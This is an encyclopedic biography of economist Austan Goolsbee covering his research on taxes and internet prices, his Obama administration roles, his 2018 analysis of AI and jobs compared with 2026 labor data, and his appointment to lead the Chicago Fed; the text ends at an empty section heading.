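# Austan Goolsbee: economist, Obama adviser and president of the Chicago Fed

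## Education and research on taxes, the internet and prices, 1991–2022

Austan Goolsbee (born 1969) is an American economist and, since January 2023, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank. In that role he sits on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Regional bank presidents attend every meeting, but most vote only in some years. He previously taught for many years at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, and in 2010 and 2011 he chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the three-member White House body that advises the US president on economics. Much of his work touches on labor productivity, or output per hour worked, which largely determines how far living standards can rise over long periods.

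Goolsbee earned a BA and an MA at Yale in 1991 and a PhD in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1995. He then joined the University of Chicago's business school, where he rose from assistant professor to the Robert P. Gwinn Professorship of Economics. He taught MBA students microeconomics, along with courses on telecom, media and technology companies and a course on economic policy that he shared with the economist Raghuram Rajan. His doctoral classes were in public economics, the study of taxes and government spending. He also wrote for general readers. His "Dismal Science" column for the online magazine Slate won a Peter Lisagor Award for journalism in 2006, and that April he began a column in the New York Times.

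Goolsbee's research is nearly all empirical, though a 2018 paper on AI and public policy is an exception. He typically studies how people respond when something such as a tax or a new technology changes what they pay, using large data sets on which stock options they cashed in, what they bought or which shops they visited. The data come from company filings, transaction records and surveys, whose questions are seldom about opinions.

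### Taxes and the pay of executives

In the 1990s many economists believed that high earners report much less income when their tax rate rises, so raising the rate brings in little revenue and does a lot of economic damage. Economists usually measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in reported income when the share of an extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps changes by one percent. The tax increase of 1993 looked like a good test. The top federal rate rose from 31 to 39.6 percent, so taxpayers in the top bracket kept about 60 cents of an extra dollar instead of 69, and the taxable income of the rich dropped sharply that year.

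In *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (2000), Goolsbee asked whether that income had disappeared or only moved to an earlier date. He collected the pay disclosures that public companies must make for their five top executives, covering more than 10,000 people from 1991 to 1995, according to Chicago Booth. Their average taxable income rose 27 percent in 1992, when Bill Clinton was campaigning on higher taxes for the rich, and then fell almost 16 percent. Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, alone accounted for more than 2 percent of the 1993 fall in income among the country's million highest-income taxpayers. He had cashed in almost $200 million of stock options on November 30, 1992, and none the next year.

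To separate income that was moved between years from income that was lost, Goolsbee related each executive's income to the share of a dollar kept after tax that year and the share kept the next year. If executives only change when they take income, the two effects should be about equal and opposite. They take income early when they expect a higher rate next year, but gain nothing from moving it if the rate stays high. His results were close to this pattern. The immediate elasticity was above one, while the elasticity after a year was at most 0.4 and probably near zero. Almost all of the response came from stock options, whose holders choose when to cash them in. On these estimates, the recent tax increases wasted 15 to 25 cents for every dollar they raised. Goolsbee told Chicago Booth that this was about the same as for taxes on anyone else, and added that he was not arguing for higher taxes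 on the rich.

The Harvard economists Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman thought the rush to cash in options in 1992 had more to do with the stock market. *The Taxation of Executive Compensation* (Hall and Liebman, 2000) used fifteen years of data on chief executives, which also covered the tax cuts of 1981 and 1986. Goolsbee's pattern appeared in their data for 1993 but around neither of the earlier reforms. In 1987 executives cashed in unusually many options although they knew that the top rate would be about ten points lower if they waited a year. The peak years for option gains (1983, 1987 and 1992) had all followed strong stock returns, which averaged 46.6 percent for the sampled firms in the year before the 1992 peak. When Hall and Liebman controlled for stock returns and the value of each executive's options, the tax effect disappeared even for 1993. They accepted Goolsbee's narrower point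 that total tax receipts from 1992 and 1993 cannot prove that the rich respond strongly.

Goolsbee (2000) replied in the same month with *Taxes, High-Income Executives, and the Perils of Revenue Estimation*. He added stock returns for the current year and the previous two to his own equation, using almost 15,000 yearly observations on the five best-paid executives at each company, including smaller companies. He agreed that the stock market mattered a great deal, finding that a one-time return of 20 percent raised an executive's ordinary income by about 11 percent in the first year. But he still found the timing effect. The coefficient was 1.04 on the share of income kept after tax this year and −0.96 on the share kept next year, which sum to a lasting elasticity of 0.08. When he left option gains out of income, tax rates had almost no effect.

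This answers the objection about 1993, though only loosely, since the −0.96 has a standard error of 0.45. It doesn't address 1981 and 1986, which came before his data begin. Hall and Liebman themselves suggested that the early 1980s might differ because options were then a much smaller part of pay. Eissa and Giertz, in *Trends in High Incomes and Behavioral Responses to Taxation*, later applied a similar method to executive pay and estimated a lasting elasticity of 0.19, again with much income shifted into the year before the 1993 increase. The timing explanation therefore looks sound for that tax increase, but less well supported as a general rule about how the rich respond to taxes.

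### Shopping and comparing prices online

In the late 1990s most Americans who bought online paid no sales tax, and state governments worried about losing their largest source of tax revenue. Nobody had measured how much the tax break mattered to buyers. Goolsbee's *In a World Without Borders* (1998), published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2000, used a December 1997 survey of more than 110,000 households by the market research company Forrester. He kept the roughly 25,000 people with internet access and matched each to their local sales tax rate. An extra percentage point of local tax raised the chance that a person had ever bought something online by half a percentage point, from an average of about 20 percent.

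High-tax places are often big cities, where people might buy online for other reasons, so Goolsbee compared people in the same metropolitan area but on different sides of a state line, as in New York or Philadelphia. The effect got larger. From this comparison he estimated that charging the existing sales taxes on internet purchases might cut the number of online buyers by up to 24 percent, which became his best-known figure. (Chicago Booth's *The Impact of Sales Tax on E-commerce* describes this as a fall in sales, which he did not estimate.) He also found that people in high-tax places were no more likely to own a computer or to be online. They were also no more likely to buy insurance, stocks or mutual funds over the internet, for which buying online saved no sales tax. These findings make it hard to argue that the effect of the tax rate only reflected a taste for technology.

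If online shoppers are that sensitive to price, the internet ought to make sellers compete harder, including those that do no business online. Jeffrey Brown, then at Harvard, and Goolsbee tested this on term life insurance, which pays out only if the buyer dies within a set number of years. From about 1996, a handful of websites let people enter their age and medical history and see quotes from many insurers within seconds. The sites sold almost no policies themselves, and people still bought from ordinary insurers. In *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, Brown and Goolsbee (2000) concluded that the growth of the internet had cut the price of term life insurance by 8 to 15 percent, saving buyers $115 million to $215 million a year.

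Brown and Goolsbee had data on almost 11,000 policies from an industry survey for 1992 to 1997, including the buyer's age, state, occupation and income. The survey did not record whether the buyer had looked at a comparison site, so they used Forrester data to estimate what share of each group (people of a certain age in a certain state, for example) was online in each year. The price of an otherwise identical policy fell faster in groups that took up the internet faster. An increase of 10 percentage points in a group's internet use lowered its prices by about 1.5 to 4.5 percent. According to Chicago Booth's *Life Insurance in the Information Age*, by 1997 prices had dropped 32 percent from their 1992 level in the three states with the most internet use, and about 13 percent in the four with the least.

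Two comparisons make the result fairly convincing. Whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings, was not listed on the sites and did not get cheaper as its buyers went online. Before the sites existed, rising internet use had no effect on term prices. Brown and Goolsbee also found that the spread of prices within a group first widened, when only a few people were well informed, and narrowed once more than about 5 percent of the group used the sites. They could not see which company had sold each policy, so some buyers may have bought cheaper insurance from a worse insurer.

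### What a nearly free product is worth

Most of what people do online is free or covered by a flat monthly fee that barely depends on use, so the usual ways of valuing a product don't work. In *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006), Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, an economist at Stanford, proposed using time instead. Internet access accounted for only about 0.2 percent of US consumer spending in 2004, but people spent around 10 percent of their leisure time online. They could have used that time for something else, including paid work, so most of what people give up to use the internet is time rather than money.

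They wanted to measure consumer surplus, the difference between the most that people would pay for something and what it costs them. In an example with invented numbers, a person could earn $20 an hour after tax, has 3,000 hours of leisure a year and spends 300 of them online. Internet access costs $240 a year, or 80 cents per hour of use. Adding the $20 the person could have earned in that hour brings the full price to $20.80 an hour.

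Next comes the question of how quickly the person would give up the internet if it cost more. Suppose that a 10 percent rise in the full price would cut use by 15 percent. If demand follows a straight line, use reaches zero once the price has risen by two thirds, to $34.67. The first hour online is then worth almost $13.87 more than it costs and the last hour nothing more, which averages out at $6.93 an hour. Over 300 hours that comes to $2,080 a year. The same sum with only the subscription fee gives a very different answer:

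| | Money only | Money and time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour online | $0.80 | $20.80 |
| Price at which use stops | $1.33 | $34.67 |
| Consumer surplus per year | $80 | $2,080 |

Economists often express such a gain as a share of "full income", which is what a person would earn by working every available hour. With 16 waking hours a day, full income in this example is $116,800, and the surplus is a little under 2 percent of it. Goolsbee and Klenow estimated the gain from the actual internet at around 2 percent of full income, or several thousand dollars per user. That is about ten times what a rough calculation from spending alone would give.

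The response to price is hard to estimate because nobody observes the price of an hour changing. Goolsbee and Klenow inferred it from wages. High earners give up more income for each hour online, so among people with internet access, the better paid should spend a smaller share of their free time there. The size of that difference indicates how sensitive demand is to price, but only if high and low earners enjoy the internet about equally, which is a strong assumption. The estimate also depends heavily on the inputs. In the example, valuing leisure at half the wage lowers the surplus to $1,080, and doubling the sensitivity to price lowers it to $1,040. Either figure is still more than four times the subscription fee, so the broad conclusion is more reliable than the exact number.

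The method also leaves out some gains. Marginal Revolution's *How much is the Internet worth?* (2006), a post on a widely read economics blog, called the paper "a good start" but pointed out that the internet also pushes prices closer to sellers' costs in many markets, and that one person's searching benefits others. Brown and Goolsbee had measured the first kind of gain in life insurance. Part of that gain goes to people who never go online, so counting hours spent online would miss it.

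### Online inflation and the lockdowns

Goolsbee and Klenow returned to studying the internet with much better data in *Internet Rising, Prices Falling* (2018). Adobe, a software company that handles web analytics for many retailers, gave them prices and quantities for millions of products sold online from 2014 to 2017. Inflation online was about one percentage point a year lower than in the official consumer price index for the same kinds of goods. An ordinary index compares only items on sale in both periods, so it misses what buyers gain by switching to new products. Accounting for the growing variety of goods lowered online inflation by roughly another two points.

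The finding also matters for measuring labor productivity. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by prices, so overstating inflation leads them to understate output per hour. The correction applies only to the goods in the Adobe data, not to rent or medical care, which make up a large share of household spending. Goolsbee and Klenow later helped develop the Adobe Digital Price Index, a regular measure of online inflation.

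In 2020 he used the same kind of data to study the pandemic. Consumer activity had collapsed that spring, and politicians were arguing over whether lifting the lockdowns would bring it back. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), Goolsbee and his Chicago colleague Chad Syverson used mobile phone records of visits to 2.25 million businesses. They compared similar businesses in the same commuting area but on opposite sides of a county or state boundary, where only one side was under a shutdown order. Visits fell by about 60 percent overall, and the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of that.

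Fear of infection seems to explain most of the remaining decline in visits. Visits started dropping before the orders took effect, and they fell further in counties with more COVID deaths. Customers also moved from large, busy stores to quieter ones in the same industry. The orders did shift business from restaurants and bars to grocery stores, but where states repealed them, the recovery was as modest as the original effect. NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* concluded that lifting restrictions does little for growth while people still fear the virus. However, a comparison across a boundary cannot detect fear that an order causes on both sides. If shutdowns in one county persuaded residents of the next that the danger was real, policy caused some of the decline that Goolsbee and Syverson counted as voluntary.

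## Adviser to Obama, White House economist and return to Chicago, 2004–2022

Goolsbee entered politics through Jeffrey Liebman, one of the two Harvard economists who had disputed his findings on executive pay. In 2004 Barack Obama, then Goolsbee's state senator, was running for the US Senate, and his policy director needed an economist. Goolsbee recalled in the Miller Center's *Austan Goolsbee Oral History* that Liebman, a friend from graduate school, declined and gave her Goolsbee's name.

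His first job was to estimate the cost of proposals by Obama's Republican opponent, Alan Keyes, who wanted to exempt the descendants of slaves from federal taxes for two generations. Goolsbee said nobody could work out the true cost, but he could produce a defensible number. When he asked how to treat future years, the campaign told him to use whichever method gave the largest total. He added up 40 years of lost revenue and got about $8 trillion. He also estimated that Keyes's plan to replace the income tax with a sales tax would need a rate of about 68 percent, because it exempted so much spending. Obama used that figure in a debate.

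Goolsbee joined Obama's presidential campaign in early 2007 as an unpaid senior economic adviser and kept teaching. He told *Chicago* magazine that he appeared at more than 200 events. Most economists with Washington experience backed Hillary Clinton, so he looked for ideas among academics who had never worked there. He soon found that the campaign picked its themes first and then wanted policies to fit them. In the oral history, he compared the adviser to a member of a racing driver's pit crew.

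Goolsbee's record on the coming crisis was mixed. In a 2007 newspaper column, he suggested that subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit, might turn out well. He later called the column "totally wrong". By January 2008, in the Marketplace interview *Obama's economic adviser on the plan* (2008), he was arguing for a stimulus to stop the trouble in housing and finance from spreading.

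### The NAFTA memo

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico was unpopular in Ohio, which held its primary on March 4, 2008. In a debate there on February 26, Clinton and Obama both said they would threaten to leave the agreement unless the other two countries renegotiated it. The next day the Canadian network CTV reported that someone on Obama's staff had called Canada's ambassador to say that this was only campaign rhetoric.

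*The Facts About 'NAFTA-Gate'* (Jackson and Novak, 2008) found no evidence of such a call. But Goolsbee had visited the Canadian consulate in Chicago on February 8, where NAFTA came up. The campaign's denials didn't account for that conversation. A spokesman said that nobody at any level had implied that Obama was backing away from his position, and Obama told a Cleveland television station, "It did not happen."

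On March 3 the Associated Press published parts of a memo by Joseph DeMora, a consulate official who had attended the meeting. According to DeMora, Goolsbee had said much of the apparent protectionism was "more reflective of political maneuvering than policy". Goolsbee answered that these were DeMora's words. He said NAFTA had taken up two or three minutes of a 40-minute conversation, and that he had never suggested anyone should ignore Obama's proposals. He accepted another sentence of the memo, in which DeMora wrote that Obama would strengthen the labor and environmental terms rather than fundamentally change the agreement. That was also Obama's public position. The campaign said Goolsbee had not been representing it, and the Canadian embassy said it regretted any suggestion that Obama held different views in private.

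The memo became a dominant story in the last hours before the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NAFTA flap comes at a bad time for Barack Obama* (2008). Clinton accused Obama of telling Ohio one thing and a foreign government another. Her campaign listed the changing accounts in a press release, *Sen. Obama Offers 5th Explanation of NAFTA-Gate*, including an early one that the consul general had contacted Goolsbee just to say hello. Clinton won Ohio by about nine points, but she had led the polls there before the memo appeared, so it is hard to say how many votes it changed.

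Goolsbee's later account is closer to DeMora's than his 2008 denials suggested. In the oral history, he remembered telling the Canadians that the trade debate felt like "a populist food fight in Iowa" and wasn't really about policy. DeMora may well have paraphrased him loosely but doesn't seem to have invented the point. Goolsbee offered to let the campaign announce that it had fired him, but Obama kept him on.

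### Two jobs and a bad forecast

After the election, Goolsbee expected to chair the Council of Economic Advisers. Obama chose Christina Romer, a Berkeley economist whom Goolsbee had brought into the campaign, and offered him one of the other two seats. Goolsbee hesitated to accept. Several of the new economic officials had worked with Robert Rubin, Bill Clinton's Treasury secretary, and Goolsbee told Obama that the appointments were a big bet on one way of thinking.

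Obama then gave Goolsbee a second job, as chief economist of the President's Economic Recovery Advisory Board, a panel of business executives, labor leaders and other outsiders. Goolsbee also served as its staff director. The board's chair was Paul Volcker, who had brought down inflation as head of the Federal Reserve in the 1980s. Goolsbee had spotted Volcker's name on the guest list of an early fundraiser and had consulted him throughout the campaign. The Senate confirmed Goolsbee to the CEA in March 2009. He told Chicago magazine in 2026 that during the crisis he also worked with Kevin Warsh, then a Fed governor and later Donald Trump's nominee to lead the Fed.

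The economic team had already spent the transition arguing about a stimulus. One group wanted money spent at once because it expected a quick recovery. Another wanted long-term projects such as a better electricity grid, and the political advisers wanted tax cuts that might attract Republican votes. By Goolsbee's account, each got about a third of the final $787 billion package.

In January 2009 Romer and Jared Bernstein, Vice President Biden's economic adviser, projected that the package would keep unemployment to about 8 percent. Unemployment passed 8 percent in February and peaked at 10 percent that October, higher than they had projected even without a stimulus. Republicans cited the forecast for years as proof that the plan had failed. Romer conceded in an interview for FRONTLINE's *The Financial Crisis* that she and other advisers had underestimated the damage from the crisis.

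Goolsbee argued that the forecast had assumed a stronger economy than there was. The first official estimate showed the economy shrinking at an annual rate of a little under 4 percent in late 2008, and later revisions raised that to more than 8 percent. Unemployment had also reached 8 percent before any of the money went out. This is a good answer to the Republican charge, but if the starting point was that far off, comparing the forecast with what happened cannot show that the stimulus worked either.

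Paul Krugman and other economists on the left thought the package was much too small. Goolsbee replied that a $2 trillion bill could never have passed. The package needed 60 votes in the Senate and got exactly 60, and the last senators to agree wanted it smaller, with more tax cuts. He added that later measures brought the total to about $2 trillion anyway. His argument about votes is stronger, because the $2 trillion total includes extensions of existing tax cuts, which prevented a tax increase but gave no one additional money.

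### Whether to save Chrysler

At the start of 2009, General Motors (GM) and Chrysler were relying on $17.4 billion in emergency loans from the Bush administration. When Goolsbee asked the CEA's staff what analysis they had done for Bush, they said they had only been asked to work out how much cash the companies needed to last until late January. Obama's advisers largely agreed on rescuing GM but were split over Chrysler, which was weaker.

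Goolsbee's view of the Chrysler rescue depended heavily on what the company's customers would do if it closed. If they bought foreign cars or no car, the jobs would disappear, but if they bought from Ford or GM, many of the jobs would move to those companies and their suppliers. In *When Chrysler could have sold for $1*, Taylor (2010) draws on a memoir by Steven Rattner, who ran the government's auto task force, to describe one analysis of this question. It found that GM would gain 300,000 customers, a quarter of Chrysler's business, which would raise GM's profit by $2.4 billion and its market value by $10 billion. Goolsbee also doubted that the market had room for three American carmakers, and feared that saving Chrysler would put Ford and GM at risk. Rattner said that Goolsbee had led the case against the rescue, according to International Business Times' *Obama team was divided on Chrysler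 rescue*.

Supporters of a rescue argued that liquidating Chrysler threatened about 300,000 jobs across the industry, including 40,000 at the company, and might bankrupt Michigan's unemployment fund. Lawrence Summers, who headed the White House National Economic Council, said it was better to spend $6 billion to save Chrysler than several billion on its liquidation. The plan relied on a partnership with the Italian carmaker Fiat, whose chief executive refused to put up any money.

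Summers asked the group to assume that Chrysler had a 50 percent chance of lasting five years, then called for a show of hands. The group voted four to three against a rescue. Rattner, who had been undecided, told Michigan Public's *Inside Obama's Auto Industry Overhaul* (2010) that he came round "after a lot of hemming and hawing". His vote made it four to four, and Summers broke the tie in Chrysler's favor. Rattner put the odds of Chrysler surviving even two years at 51 percent.

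The participants disagree about what happened next. In Taylor's version, Obama received a memo with the arguments on both sides. Goolsbee said someone had removed the opposing case from the memo and the doubters were not invited to the meeting. Obama asked whether the recommendation was unanimous, learned that it wasn't, and sent for Goolsbee, who ran to the Oval Office and took the only empty seat, the vice president's. Goolsbee made his case and Summers argued back. Goolsbee gave no date, but this was probably the morning of March 26, when Obama discussed Chrysler for 20 minutes and put off the decision. That evening, after another 45 minutes of argument, Obama gave Chrysler 30 days to reach an agreement with Fiat.

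Chrysler went through bankruptcy that spring and came out under Fiat's management. It was still in business five years later, and the Treasury recovered about $11.2 billion of the $12.5 billion it had committed to the company. Rattner estimated the loss to taxpayers for the carmakers as a whole at around $10 billion out of $82 billion, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Steven Rattner*. In 2015 Goolsbee and Alan Krueger, his successor at the CEA, published a retrospective in which they called themselves "thrilled and relieved".

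Goolsbee was wrong about the outcome he feared most, though a good result does not prove that a bet with a 51 percent chance of success was wise. He was also judging a collapsed market. Americans bought about 10 million new cars and light trucks in 2009 and more than 17 million in 2015, enough demand to support all three companies. His main economic argument remains untested because nobody can observe how many of Chrysler's customers would have gone to Ford or GM if Chrysler had closed.

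Outside economists and lawyers still disagree about the auto rescue. In *Reluctant Heroes Austan Goolsbee and Alan Krueger*, Kling complained that the two had ignored its unseen costs. *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies*, a chapter from the free-market Mercatus Center, concludes that the companies might well have survived an ordinary bankruptcy with less government involvement. The Economic Policy Institute's *By Saving Billions in Retiree Health and Pension Benefits* argues that Goolsbee and Krueger undersold the rescue, because it also protected retired workers' benefits.

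### Chairing the CEA

Romer left in September 2010 and Obama made Goolsbee chair. At 41 he was the youngest member of the cabinet, according to MIT Technology Review's *Obama's Stand-Up Economist*. Unemployment was about 9.5 percent when he took over and 9 percent when he left eleven months later. Growth was also slow, at an annual rate of 0.4 percent in the first quarter of 2011 and 1.3 percent in the second, according to official estimates that July.

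Much of his work was explaining policy to the public. In the White House Whiteboard videos, he used a marker and a board to explain a subject in a few minutes. One video covered the tax agreement of December 2010. George W. Bush's tax cuts were about to expire. Obama had wanted to keep them only for households earning less than $250,000 a year, but he agreed to extend all of them for two years. In return, Republicans accepted longer unemployment benefits and a two-percentage-point cut in workers' payroll tax for 2011. Goolsbee defended the deal, arguing that the help for workers and the unemployed was much larger than the tax cuts for high earners.

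He had less success with the debt limit, the legal cap on federal borrowing. Congress has to raise it periodically to pay for spending it has already approved, and in 2011 Republicans refused to do so without large spending cuts. That January, Goolsbee warned that people who talked of blocking an increase deeply misunderstood what a default would do. He also thought the recession had caused most of the deficit. By his figures, the annual deficit had grown by $800 billion to $1 trillion, while the stimulus cost about $250 billion in its most expensive year.

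Goolsbee and his colleagues prepared two whiteboard talks on the budget dispute, but the White House held them back to avoid upsetting the negotiations with Republicans. When the negotiations broke down, the public had heard little of the administration's case, and Goolsbee later called the silence "a major messaging mistake". Congress raised the debt limit on August 2, 2011, in a deal centered on spending cuts. Goolsbee left office on August 5, and the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded US government debt three hours later, by his account.

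### Back at Booth

Goolsbee returned to his professorship in Chicago, where some colleagues told him, more or less, that he had wasted five years of his career. In December 2018 Mayor Rahm Emanuel, Obama's former chief of staff, appointed him to the Chicago Board of Education, where he served into 2019. That year he endorsed Pete Buttigieg for the Democratic presidential nomination, and in 2020 he co-chaired the economic advisory council of Joe Biden's campaign.

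## First paper on AI and early years at the Chicago Fed, 2017–2025

In September 2017, after returning to Booth, Goolsbee presented a short paper on AI at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of mostly academic economists. He released it in May 2018 as *Public Policy in an AI Economy* (Goolsbee, 2018). In it, he used "AI" loosely to mean a cluster of productivity improvements based on information technology.

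Goolsbee thought the main economic effect of AI would depend on how good the technology was, while most public discussion at the time was about robots taking jobs. Better medical diagnosis, safer roads and less time driving in traffic would all raise real incomes, much as his time-use research had found for the internet. Productivity growth in rich economies had also been slow, and the economist Robert Gordon had argued that this was close to permanent because path-breaking ideas had become scarce. Goolsbee pointed out that Gordon would be wrong if AI succeeded in the way that pessimists about jobs feared.

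### How quickly jobs disappear

Goolsbee noted that technology had displaced huge numbers of workers over the previous century without a lasting rise in unemployment. He was no more worried about white-collar workers, who had historically found it easier than low-skilled workers to change industry or move. He thought the effect depended on how fast the change came. As an example, he supposed that self-driving vehicles eliminated the jobs of all 3.5 million Americans who drove trucks, buses and taxis in 2015. Over 15 years, that would be about 19,000 jobs a month. Around 5.1 million Americans left or lost a job each month in 2017, so the drivers would add less than 0.4 percent to that number. If the loss took only two years, he wrote, the impact would be "quite significant".

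He didn't work out the two-year case, which comes to about 146,000 jobs a month, or 2.9 percent of separations. That still looks small, but comparing with all separations understates the effect, because most people who leave a job do so by choice. There were about 1.6 million layoffs in September 2026. The 15-year case would add about 1 percent to that number and the two-year case about 9 percent, which fits his distinction between slow and fast change much better.

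Goolsbee expected several things to slow adoption. Self-driving cars would probably cost far more than ordinary ones, and by some measures ride-share drivers could barely cover the cost of the cars they already had. People are also slow to take up better products. Millions were paying more than the market rate on mortgages they could have refinanced, and trillions of dollars sat in expensive investment funds that index funds tend to beat. Finally, AI works best for people like those in its training data. A car that learned to drive in Silicon Valley might do badly on dirt roads or in snow, so rural areas would adopt it later and benefit less. He thought this would widen the gaps between regions and between income groups.

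Business use of AI has been about as uneven as he expected. Goldman Sachs economists estimated that 25 percent of US workplaces used AI in late 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share was above 60 percent in computing and publishing, while growth had slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. But overall use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, so inertia has held them back less than they expected.

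### The jobs argument in 2026

The layoffs that companies blame on AI are few by Goolsbee's standard. Goldman counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, a quarter of the rate in his 15-year example. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Goldman's model put the net loss higher, at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, in the industries that AI affects. Construction jobs exposed to data centers were 319,000 above trend, though Lichtenberg notes that this work ends when the buildings are finished.

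A company can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or roughly 17,000 a month, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That monthly decline is close to the 19,000 in Goolsbee's example, and a count of separations would not show it.

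It is much less clear how far AI is responsible. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and the old trend might not have continued anyway. Job postings provide slightly better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. These fields are among the most exposed to AI, though one month of data is weak evidence. AI may also be affecting pay, since *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found slower wage growth in exposed occupations but no detectable job losses.

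Goolsbee's example also spreads the losses evenly over 15 years, but automation may displace workers less evenly. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that it displaces few workers in a healthy economy and many more in a downturn, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. If AI follows the same pattern, many years' worth of job losses could happen in one or two years of recession.

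The total number of displaced workers may also be much larger than the number of drivers. In 2018 Goolsbee illustrated the pessimistic view with a McKinsey estimate that automation might destroy 73 million jobs by 2030. McKinsey's newer report, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers (between 6 million and 16 million) may need a new occupation over the next decade. The two estimates measure different things, but 11 million over ten years is about 92,000 a month, nearly five times the monthly rate in Goolsbee's slow case.

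As he expected, there has been no wave of layoffs so far. In October 2026 the monthly layoff rate was 1 percent, near its historic low. His reassurance about white-collar workers looks weaker. He based it on how well they had moved between jobs, which is little help to someone who can't get a first job.

### Basic income and other policies

Goolsbee then considered the possibility that he was wrong and AI would quickly displace huge numbers of workers. Many people who expect this favor a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. He saw three problems with it.

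One objection to a universal basic income (UBI) is that some people work only because they have to, and would stop. Goolsbee conceded that separating income from work might be an advantage if AI had already caused high unemployment. The objection therefore applies mainly to introducing a UBI too early, and is weak in the scenario he was discussing.

Another is that a UBI takes money away from the very poor unless the government spends more in total. His illustration of this contains an arithmetic mistake. He wrote that $50 billion could provide 25 million of the poorest and sickest people with $25,000 each, or 100 million people with $5,000 each. The correct amounts are $2,000 and $500. The version published as a book chapter, Goolsbee's *Public Policy in an AI Economy* (2019), repeats the error. His two payments would also need different budgets, as the last two rows show:

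| Total budget | Each of 25 million people | Each of 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $2,000 | $500 |
| $500 billion | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| $625 billion | $25,000 | $6,250 |

The argument still holds, because sharing any fixed sum among four times as many people leaves each with a quarter as much. The mistake understates his case, since paying 100 million people $5,000 would cost ten times what he said. However, he counted only what the government pays out. The government could tax the money back from people who don't need it, which would work much like the negative income tax that Milton Friedman proposed and that Goolsbee called a close relative of UBI.

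The third problem is political. Supporters of the purest version want cash to replace programs such as food aid and medical care for the poor. Some people would lose the money to gambling or a Ponzi scheme and then turn up at an emergency room, or their children would go hungry. Goolsbee doubted that a rich society would turn them away, since it had created those programs to avoid doing so. Gene Sperling, who also advised Obama, held a similar view of cash in a 2026 essay that Irwin and Brown describe. He wanted governments to prioritize full employment, using revenue from AI to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education.

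Goolsbee expected the other big disputes to be about pricing, data and competition. He thought sellers had so far used AI far more than buyers had. If AI let sellers charge each customer a different price, their profit margins would probably rise, and consumers might respond by demanding limits on such pricing and on how companies use personal data. He also expected high fixed costs and network effects (a product becoming more useful as more people use it) to leave many industries with one or two dominant companies. This would revive antitrust policy, as the great mergers of the late nineteenth century had done.

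He ended by asking whether AI could take over the work of policymakers. He thought it might help a regulator estimate whether a bank's loans were about to default, where there is plenty of past data. But governments have known for years what an aging population will do to Social Security and still haven't agreed on who should pay. He had similar doubts about AI's ability to help decide whether the Federal Reserve should raise interest rates, a decision he would vote on five years later.

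### Appointment to the Chicago Fed

On December 1, 2022, the Chicago Fed (2022) announced that Goolsbee would succeed Charles Evans, who was retiring after 15 years as president. He took office on January 9, 2023. The bank's district covers Iowa and most of Illinois, Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin. Directors with no ties to banks choose the president, and the Fed's Board of Governors must approve the choice. The Chicago Fed's president votes on the FOMC every other year, more often than most regional bank presidents, so Goolsbee had a vote in 2023 and 2025.

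Two of the seven governors, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, abstained on Goolsbee's appointment, and neither gave a reason. Bloomberg's *Trump Fed appointees withheld vote on Obama aide for Chicago Fed* revealed this, citing a record of the vote. Donald Trump had appointed both, and Waller led the board's oversight of the regional banks. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, and the other four governors supported Goolsbee.

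The main objection to his appointment was that he was too partisan. He had spent years defending Democrats on television and had once said that Trump carried a "cloud of dirt" everywhere he went. Bloomberg's *Goolsbee's appointment at Chicago Fed points to rising political tension* found that four of the six directors who chose him had given money to Democrats, but no evidence that this influenced them. Peter Conti-Brown, a Fed scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, thought a political background was acceptable for officials vetted by elected politicians, but not for someone chosen by a private board.

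That complaint was more about the process than about Goolsbee. Michael Strain of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, who disagreed with him on many policies, called him "a serious scholar". Fox Business' *New top Fed official has been critic of Biden agenda* pointed out that Goolsbee had also criticized Democratic policies, including Biden's student loan relief. Bloomberg's *Chicago Fed Appoints Ex-Obama Adviser Goolsbee as New President* (2022) noted that no regional Fed bank had ever had a Latino president. Senator Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat who had repeatedly asked the Fed to change that, objected for this reason.

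AP's *Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago Names Ex-Obama Adviser Austan Goolsbee* predicted that he would be a "dove", an official who stresses low interest rates to support hiring. It also noted that in July 2021 he had thought high inflation was unlikely to last. This was a common mistake. By the Fed's preferred measure, prices rose 6 percent in the year to October 2022.

### The golden path

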